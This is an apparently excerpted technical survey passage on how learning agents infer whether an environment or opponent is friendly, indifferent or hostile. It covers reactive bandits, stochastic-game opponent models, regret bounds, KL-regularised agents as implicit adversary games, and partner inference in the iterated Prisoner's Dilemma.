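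Suppose that before each round the agent secretly chooses at random between two strategies, pulling arm 1 with probability 0.8 or pulling it with probability 0.2. Calculation shows that in the rounds where the agent pulls arm 1, bandit C puts the reward there 27% of the time with the first strategy and 55% of the time with the second. Only the strategy can explain this difference, because the agent pulled the same arm in both cases.

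The test fails with pure strategies. If the agent always pulls arm 1 under one strategy and always pulls arm 2 under the other, the action reveals the strategy, and I(π; z | x) is zero whatever the bandit does. A bandit that reads the agent's strategy would then produce the same data as one that sees the pull before placing the reward. The 28-round comparison above therefore works only if the agent already knows that the bandit can't see the pull. With the 0.8 and 0.2 strategies, the agent needs about 110 rounds to get the same 20-to-1 evidence against a bandit that sees the pull.

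This approach needs no assumption about the form of the environment's response, but it doesn't show whether a detected reaction helps or harms the agent. Estimates from finite data are also above zero even for an indifferent bandit. In this example, the excess is about 0.01 nats after 100 rounds, compared with a true value of 0.027 for bandit C. If the agent changes strategy on a schedule instead of at random, an environment that happens to drift over the same period will also look reactive.

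### A learner for reactive bandits

In 2015 work on reactive bandits, Ortega and colleagues had already combined Bayesian updating with Thompson sampling and tested the resulting learner on bandits with Gaussian rewards. They compared it with other bandit algorithms, including UCB1, which pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for arms it has tried less often. According to their poster, the learner found the true parameter very quickly and its mixed strategy converged to the optimal one. UCB1's pull frequencies did not converge to the optimum, which is unsurprising because UCB1 treats each arm's payoffs as independent of how often the agent pulls it.

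Ortega and Legg measured performance by policy pseudo-regret and found a qualitative difference between their learner and the established algorithms. Ordinary regret compares what the agent earned with what another arm would have yielded if the environment had behaved the same way. Policy regret also accounts for how the environment would have responded to the alternative strategy. In the two-armed example, an agent that always pulls arm 1 of the friendly bandit B earns 0.64 per round and has no ordinary regret, because arm 2 would have yielded only 0.36 if the rewards had stayed where they were. Its policy regret is 0.16 per round, because the bandit would have moved the rewards if the agent had switched to arm 2.

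A calculation suggests that β can be easier to learn with the four Gaussian arms described earlier than in the two-armed bandit, because a foe with β = −2 lowers the mean of every arm the agent uses. If the agent knows the arms' original means and variances, it can estimate β with a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 rounds of its equilibrium strategy. Pulling all four arms equally often gives a standard error of about 0.26, whereas an even mixture in the two-armed bandit gives no information about β. If it doesn't know the means, the agent again has to vary its strategy to distinguish a bad arm from a hostile bandit.

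The bandits in these experiments behave as the learner assumes, so the results show only that the method can recover the parameter when the model is right. They do not show that it can recognise an enemy.

### An opponent model for stochastic games

Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted to estimate an opponent's parameter so that a computer game could match its strength to the person playing, because computer opponents that play perfectly bore people. They extended the KL penalties to stochastic games, in which each pair of actions earns a reward and determines the next situation.

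Let W(s,x,z) be the agent's long-run value, penalties included, if it plays x and the opponent plays z in situation s. Their model first summarises how good each opponent action is for the agent:

V(s,z) = (1/α)·log(average over x of exp(α·W(s,x,z)))

The agent then predicts that the opponent will choose z with probability proportional to exp(β·V(s,z)). Both players have uniform priors. The agent watches the opponent's moves and adjusts its estimate of β in small gradient steps toward the value that makes those moves most probable. The estimate rises when the opponent's move was better for the agent than predicted, and falls when it was worse. The agent learns W by trial and error at the same time.

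Fixing the prior only assumes away the ambiguity between hostility and bad luck. An opponent with β = 0 and a habit of standing in the agent's way would get a negative estimate. The formula also does not use the agent's actual strategy in the current round, so the estimate measures whether the opponent's moves tend to suit the agent, not whether they change when the agent's plans do.

#### The gridworld and Pong

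The first test used a grid of 5 by 6 cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for picking up an object and lost 0.02 for every move, and the two players could block each other. A perfectly rational foe could always keep the agent from the object, while a weaker one made mistakes that the agent could exploit. With α at 20 or 5 and β between −20 and 20, the agent received more reward when the opponent was friendlier and when the agent was less constrained.

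Grau-Moya and colleagues then hid the opponent's parameter from an agent with α = 10. The true value was 5 for one opponent and −10 for another. The estimate reached the correct value for both opponents from three starting guesses.

In the video game Pong, each player had nine actions, and a neural network learned the values of all 81 combinations. An agent with α = 20 lost to an opponent with β = −50 but did well against weak or cooperative ones. To test balancing, "Modeling Friends and Foes" paired an opponent with β = −20 with a much stronger agent with α = 50. During play, the agent then reset α to the size of its current estimate of β plus a chosen margin. When α was close to the estimated size of β, the average reward was about zero, so the two sides were evenly matched. This shows that the estimate is useful for adjusting difficulty, which requires less accuracy than getting β right.

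#### What the regret bounds guarantee

Grau-Moya and colleagues also bound the estimator's regret, here meaning how much worse it predicts the opponent's moves than the best β chosen in hindsight. Against a fixed opponent, the total regret over R rounds of data collection grows like √R, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the opponent changes, the bound is multiplied by one plus the sum of the squared changes in the best-fitting β. The average still shrinks towards zero if that sum stays bounded, but if the opponent keeps changing, the bound can grow too fast to guarantee this.

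Low regret guarantees good predictions but not a correct estimate of β, because several values of β may predict equally well. Ortega and Legg therefore go too far when they conclude that the method is sure to approximate a fixed opponent's β correctly. In an extreme case, the two-armed matching game with uniform priors, V is the same for both of the opponent's actions. The model then gives each action probability 1/2 for every β, so any estimate has zero regret, however wrong it is.

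#### An opponent that sees the action

The same game also shows a problem with the formulas themselves. As the example with bandit C showed, Grau-Moya and colleagues' formula for the agent's policy assumes that the opponent sees the agent's action before moving. Their formula for the opponent's policy assumes the reverse, and both can't be true at once. In the matching game, an agent and opponent following these formulas each choose an arm by coin toss, even when the opponent is strongly friendly. They earn 0.5 on average, when they could earn almost 1 by settling on one arm.

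For α = 10 and β = −10, the agent's formula gives the game a value of 0.07, because it is based on a foe that sees the agent's move. The corresponding formula for the foe gives 0.93. The correct value in the simultaneous game is 0.5 for both. Ortega and Legg's proof that the two sides agree on a single value relies on the minimax theorem and holds for simultaneous play, but these closed-form policies don't solve the simultaneous game.

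The gridworld test could not have revealed the problem, since the opponents followed the same model that the estimator assumed. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that if an opponent follows some other policy, the estimate converges to the β that brings the model's policy closest to the real one. The method therefore returns an estimate for every opponent, including one whose goals are unrelated to the agent's. That estimate may change when the agent moves to a part of the game where their goals conflict more or less often.

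### Inferring how much a partner cares

More recent work separates several things that β combines. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent puts a fixed weight λ, between 0 and 1, on its partner's payoff and 1 − λ on its own.

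An agent can infer its partner's disposition with a particle filter, a method that tracks many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that predict the partner's moves well. Each guess has four parts: the partner's general bias towards cooperating, its tendency to reciprocate the agent's previous move, how precisely it follows its preferences, and its λ. The agent also values actions that it expects to reveal more about the partner's λ, so it has a direct incentive to test the partner, unlike an agent that uses Thompson sampling.

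The inferred bias became strongly positive against a partner with λ = 0.7 and negative against one with λ = 0.1. These partners differed in how much they cared about the agent's payoff, but the difference appeared in the estimated bias. This can happen because the bias and 5λ enter the model's formula only as a sum, so raising the bias by 1 and lowering λ by 0.2 leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the range of guesses the filter starts with can separate a partner that cares from one that cooperates out of habit. The hostile and unlucky bandits were also hard to tell apart, but here the agent can't resolve the ambiguity by changing strategy.

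Learning about the partner changed behaviour only modestly. When the agent's own λ was 0.4 and the partner's was 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds. When the agent's own λ was 0.2, it rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%. Two agents with λ = 0 never cooperated with each other, whether or not they could learn. Two learning agents with λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds, but an agent of this kind scored 4.99 points less per round than a selfish partner. It could infer that the partner was exploiting it, but it kept cooperating because its own λ was fixed.

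λ describes what a player wants, whereas β describes how its behaviour responds to the agent's strategy. A partner with λ = 0 is selfish, and it may react strongly to the agent in pursuit of its own payoff, while an environment with β = 0 does not react at all. Albarracin and colleagues also give separate parameters to concern for the other player and the ability to act on it, which the size of β combines, though they confirm that multiplying both payoff weights by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the precision by it.

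The one-shot model cannot represent reciprocity. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, so a single position between friend and foe describes it badly. Recognising such a partner helps only if the agent looks ahead. With λ = 0.3, an agent that considered just the current round cooperated with tit-for-tat 47% of the time. Planning two rounds ahead raised the cooperation rate to 95% and the agent's average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93.

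The range of λ from 0 to 1 also leaves out hostility. When Albarracin and colleagues allowed negative weights on the partner's payoff, pairs of purely spiteful agents defected together in every round, and pairs of purely selfish agents did so in 99.9% of rounds. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is both selfish and harmful, so an agent would need a different game to tell a foe from a selfish partner.

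## What the model offers the design of robust agents

Ortega and Legg conclude that an agent that does not finely distinguish between attitudes will play strictly suboptimal strategies, even when the environment is friendly. To show how much reward an agent can lose this way, the table gives the expected reward per round, calculated from the best-response formula, for three strategies against two-armed bandits that differ only in β.

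| Agent's strategy | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 | β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 (suits β = 1 and β = 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 30–70 mixture (suits β = −1) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 40–60 mixture (suits β = −2) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An agent that mistakes the friend for an enemy with β = −1 earns 0.58 instead of 0.80. One that mistakes this enemy for an indifferent bandit earns 0.36, whereas hedging would have earned 0.50. Mistaking the friend for an indifferent bandit doesn't reduce the reward here, because arm 2 is the right choice for both, but with the four Gaussian arms the same mistake reduced the agent's reward by more than half.

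The model can be used to calculate how likely an enemy must be before an agent should hedge. Suppose the agent must choose between always pulling arm 2 and hedging with the 30–70 mixture. If the bandit is either indifferent or the enemy with β = −1, hedging is better once the enemy is more than 29% likely. If the bandit is either the friend or that enemy, the threshold rises to 61%, because hedging would lose the friend's help.

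### A classifier whose labels react

Ortega and Legg's last experiment replaces the bandit with a data source. The agent picks a linear classifier, which divides a plane with a straight line and labels the points on either side differently. Two weights and two offsets, each with five possible values, determine the classifier, so there are 625 possible settings. The environment picks from the same 625 settings to determine the true labels of 25 points on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent's utility is the number of points it classifies correctly.

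The agent started with a uniform prior, while the environment's prior favoured labels that resembled those of one particular classifier. Ortega and Legg first let the agent adapt to an indifferent environment, with α = 30. This gave a sharper classifier with fewer mistakes far from the dividing line. They then held that classifier fixed and made the environment hostile, to simulate an attack on a trained system. At β = −0.1, the environment moved one class of points towards the classifier's dividing line. At β = −1, it flipped the labels, and the expected error came close to its maximum.

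These values of β have a larger effect than their size suggests, because utility here can be as high as 25. If utility were instead the share of points classified correctly, the same two environments would have β = −2.5 and β = −25. If the classifier scores 20 points fewer on one labelling than on another, β = −1 multiplies the prior odds of the first against the second by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The prior odds between any two possible settings are at most 25 to 1, so they can offset little of that factor. At β = −0.1 the factor is only about 7.

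When the agent could react too, with α = 10, it slightly randomised its classifier. This kept the environment from flipping the labels completely and significantly improved the agent's performance. Randomising helped for the same reason as in the bandit. Every classifier in the set has an opposite that reverses its labels (except for points exactly on the line), so an agent that picks one of the two by coin toss gets half the points right on average, whatever the environment does. With a friendly environment (β = 1), the agent and the environment settled on a sharp dividing line that matched nearly all the labels.

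The experiment shows that the formulas give sensible results with hundreds of actions, and that a friendly data source needs a different classifier from a hostile one. It is weak evidence about real attacks, because the environment follows the model by construction and the classifier is not tested on new points. The attack also changes the labels, whereas the best-known attacks on neural networks make small changes to the inputs. Ortega and Legg leave open whether randomising a network's weights would protect it from such adversarial examples, and whether "friendly examples" exist that a network could exploit.

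### The friend-or-foe rooms

A year earlier, *AI Safety Gridworlds* had tested two learning algorithms on this problem in its two-box test world, which has three rooms. In the white room, the reward goes in a random box. In the green room, a friend predicts which box the agent will open and puts the reward there. In the red room, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the other box. Both predict by smoothed fictitious play, which estimates the agent's next choice from its past choices and gives recent ones more weight.

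The DeepMind team tested A2C and Rainbow, both recent algorithms at the time. A2C learns the probabilities of its actions directly, so it can learn a mixed strategy. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one, except for a share of random moves that shrinks during training. Both did well with the friend, and Rainbow also did well in the white room in most runs. With the foe, Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random move took it left or right, which made its choice of box random. This stopped working as random moves became rare. By calculation, when 1% of moves are random, about 60% of 100-step episodes contain no random step to the side. A2C learned to randomise and came close to the best result in all three rooms.

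The team trained a separate copy of the agent in each room, so neither algorithm had to tell a friend from a foe. The result shows that one learning rule can produce three suitable strategies when each environment stays the same for a million steps. An agent that meets a stranger has to find the right strategy much faster.

The foe in the red room also differs from the one in Ortega and Legg's model because it knows only the agent's past choices, not its current strategy. An agent that remembered its own choices could beat this foe by always opening the box that the agent had opened less often recently. A2C and Rainbow had no memory here, so the team compared them with the best strategy that ignores the past.

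### Always assuming a limited adversary

Designers can also make an agent robust without estimating β at all. One way is to have it prepare for a limited adversary in every environment. Ortega and Lee showed that an agent with a KL penalty already does this. Its free energy, the expected utility minus the penalty, equals the outcome of a game against an imaginary adversary that attaches a charge C(x) to each action. In the scaling that *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* uses, the agent maximises

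min over C of Σ P(x)·[U(x) − C(x)] + (1/α)·[Σ Q(x)·exp(α·C(x)) − 1]

The adversary wants high charges on the actions the agent uses, but the second term imposes a penalty that grows exponentially with each charge. Its best choice is C(x) = (1/α)·log(P(x)/Q(x)). This charge is positive for actions the agent takes with higher probability than under its prior, and negative, a subsidy, for those it takes with lower probability. When the agent plays its optimal strategy, these charges make all actions equally good.

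In the indifferent bandit, whose arms give rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, an agent with α = 5 and a uniform prior pulls the second arm 73% of the time. The imaginary adversary subtracts 0.076 from the second arm's reward and adds 0.124 to the first's, so that both are worth 0.524.

"Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary" also works out which real changes in reward such an agent withstands. If Δ(x) is the amount by which the reward for x falls, the condition is

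Σ Q(x)·exp(α·Δ(x)) ≤ 1

For every change that meets the condition, the agent's expected reward is at least the free energy it computed from the original rewards, which is 0.524 in the example. By a standard inequality, the expected loss Σ P(x)·Δ(x) is at most (1/α)·KL(P||Q) plus (1/α)·log Σ Q(x)·exp(α·Δ(x)). The condition makes the last term zero or negative, so the expected loss can't exceed the KL penalty the agent has already subtracted.

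The condition rules out a fall in all rewards at once, because a loss on one action must come with gains on others. It also rules out the reactive bandits. If a bandit shifts a share d of the rewards from one arm to the other, a uniform prior gives the average of exp(α·d) and exp(−α·d), which is above 1 unless d is zero.

The agent may still do well without a guarantee. With α = 5, it earns 0.49 per round from the enemy with β = −1, almost as much as the mixture designed for that enemy. With α = 30, it would hardly randomise and would earn only 0.36. The designer therefore has to choose the amount of hedging in advance, and the agent hedges against every environment. With α = 5, it earns 0.55 instead of 0.60 from the indifferent bandit, and 0.59 instead of 0.80 from the friend.

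### Algorithms for random and adversarial bandits

Other algorithms do well whether losses are random or chosen by an adversary, without identifying which. Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, define the goal in terms of regret against the best single arm. Over T rounds, this regret should grow no faster than √T when the losses are arbitrary, and no faster than log T when each arm's losses come from a fixed distribution.

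Tsallis-INF, the algorithm they analyse, keeps an estimate L_i of each arm's total loss. It sees only the loss of the arm it pulls, so it divides that loss by the probability of pulling the arm, which makes the estimate correct on average. For losses between 0 and 1, it then chooses the probabilities x_i that minimise

Σ L_i·x_i − 4·√t·Σ √x_i

The second sum favours spreading the pulls. If one arm is worse than the best by Δ in every round, it falls behind by Δ·t after t rounds, which soon outweighs the √t in the second term. Its probability shrinks to about 4/(Δ²·t), so the number of wasted pulls over T rounds grows like log T. If an enemy keeps the arms close together, this gap doesn't open and the algorithm keeps spreading its pulls.

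Research on these algorithms began in 2012 and is still active. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret...* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient version whose regret against an enemy grows with the square root of the best arm's total loss rather than of the number of rounds. The regret therefore stays small if some arm rarely loses, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the best arm's total loss or the number of rounds beforehand.

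This is strong protection in the two-armed bandit. One of the arms must hold the reward in at least half the rounds, so an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks to zero eventually earns at least 0.5 per round on average, as much as the equilibrium strategy earns. It does so against any enemy and without estimating β, but it may take a long time. Lee and Orabona's bound guarantees an average within 0.1 of 0.5 only after about 100,000 rounds, though they did not try to keep its constants small.

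Ortega and Legg point out that these algorithms leave out friendly environments and do not distinguish degrees of friendliness or hostility. Because they are designed only to keep ordinary regret low, they can get less reward than a friendly environment would give, like the agent that always pulled arm 1 of bandit B.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a better measure against opponents that react. To keep it low, their agent pulls each arm many times in a row, for longer than the opponent's memory, and learns from the average. But they compare the agent only with fixed arms, which is too lenient a test against an enemy. Against the bandit with β = −1, no fixed arm earns more than 0.36, so an agent could have no policy regret and still earn far less than the 0.50 it would get by randomising. *Minimax-Optimal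 Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) avoids this by comparing the learner with whole policies, which may randomise, but it assumes that the adversary responds only to a limited number of the learner's recent policies.

The choice of measure matters in repeated games too. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two who play tit-for-tat get 0.6 each, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues propose a measure under which tit-for-tat has low regret, and in their experiments on games such as the stag hunt, minimising their measures could lead to more cooperation. They also prove that no player can keep this regret low without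 limits on how the players use their memory.

### Training against varied partners

A third approach relies on experience instead of explicit inference. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). The partner was another learning agent in half the games and followed a fixed, randomly drawn rule in the rest. The rule gave the partner's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from the moves alone.

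They learned to do so within a single game. An agent trained only on the fixed rules quickly identified the rule it faced and switched to the best response. The rules include tit-for-tat and other forms of reciprocity, which a single β cannot describe. Agents trained on the full mixture also learned to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues told the agents who their partner was, or removed the fixed rules, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection.

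This adaptability also makes an agent exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of an adaptive one learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation in the full mixture to this mutual pressure. An agent that meets an extorting opponent after its training has ended cannot learn to push back in this way.

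This kind of training can preserve the gains from a friend, but only if the training partners included similar friends. It also doesn't produce a number like β that a designer could inspect to see how the agent has judged its partner.

### An enemy that begins well

Estimating β lets the agent cooperate with friends and hedge against enemies, but it leaves the agent vulnerable if the environment changes. Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, the indifferent bandit and the enemy with β = −1, and pulls arm 2 while the first looks more likely. The bandit is indifferent for 1,000 rounds and then turns hostile. By calculation, the agent needs about 1,000 more rounds before the enemy looks more likely. Over those 2,000 rounds it collects about 960 rewards, while the 30–70 mixture would have collected about 1,040. Giving more weight to recent rounds would shorten the delay but make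 the estimate noisier.

One remedy is for the learner to start with a strategy for random environments, watch for signs of an adversary, and switch permanently to a robust strategy if it finds them. Auer and Chiang introduced this approach in 2016, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) adopts it for learners that compare several options at once. In the two-armed bandit, the natural starting strategy is to pull arm 2, which suits both the friend and the indifferent bandit and is also the best test for the enemy. But because the switch is permanent, an agent that mistook the friend for an enemy and adopted the 30–70 mixture would lose 0.22 per round from then on.

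Thompson sampling can also work without assuming that the environment stays the same. In *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, Terenin and Negrea (2025) give the agent a prior over the adversary's possible future moves. In each round the agent simulates one such future, adds it to the actual past, and picks the action that does best over both. Its regret is the regret expected under the prior plus an excess that arises because the real adversary differs from the imagined one. With a suitable prior, the total grows only like √T against any adversary. The analysis requires the agent to see what every action would have earned, as it does in the two-armed bandit. Regret is again measured against the best fixed action, so the guarantee doesn't account for how a friend would have responded to a different strategy.

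No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that sets losses based only on the agent's first move, which the agent must make before it has any data. If the agent picks one particular arm on that move, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it never loses anything.
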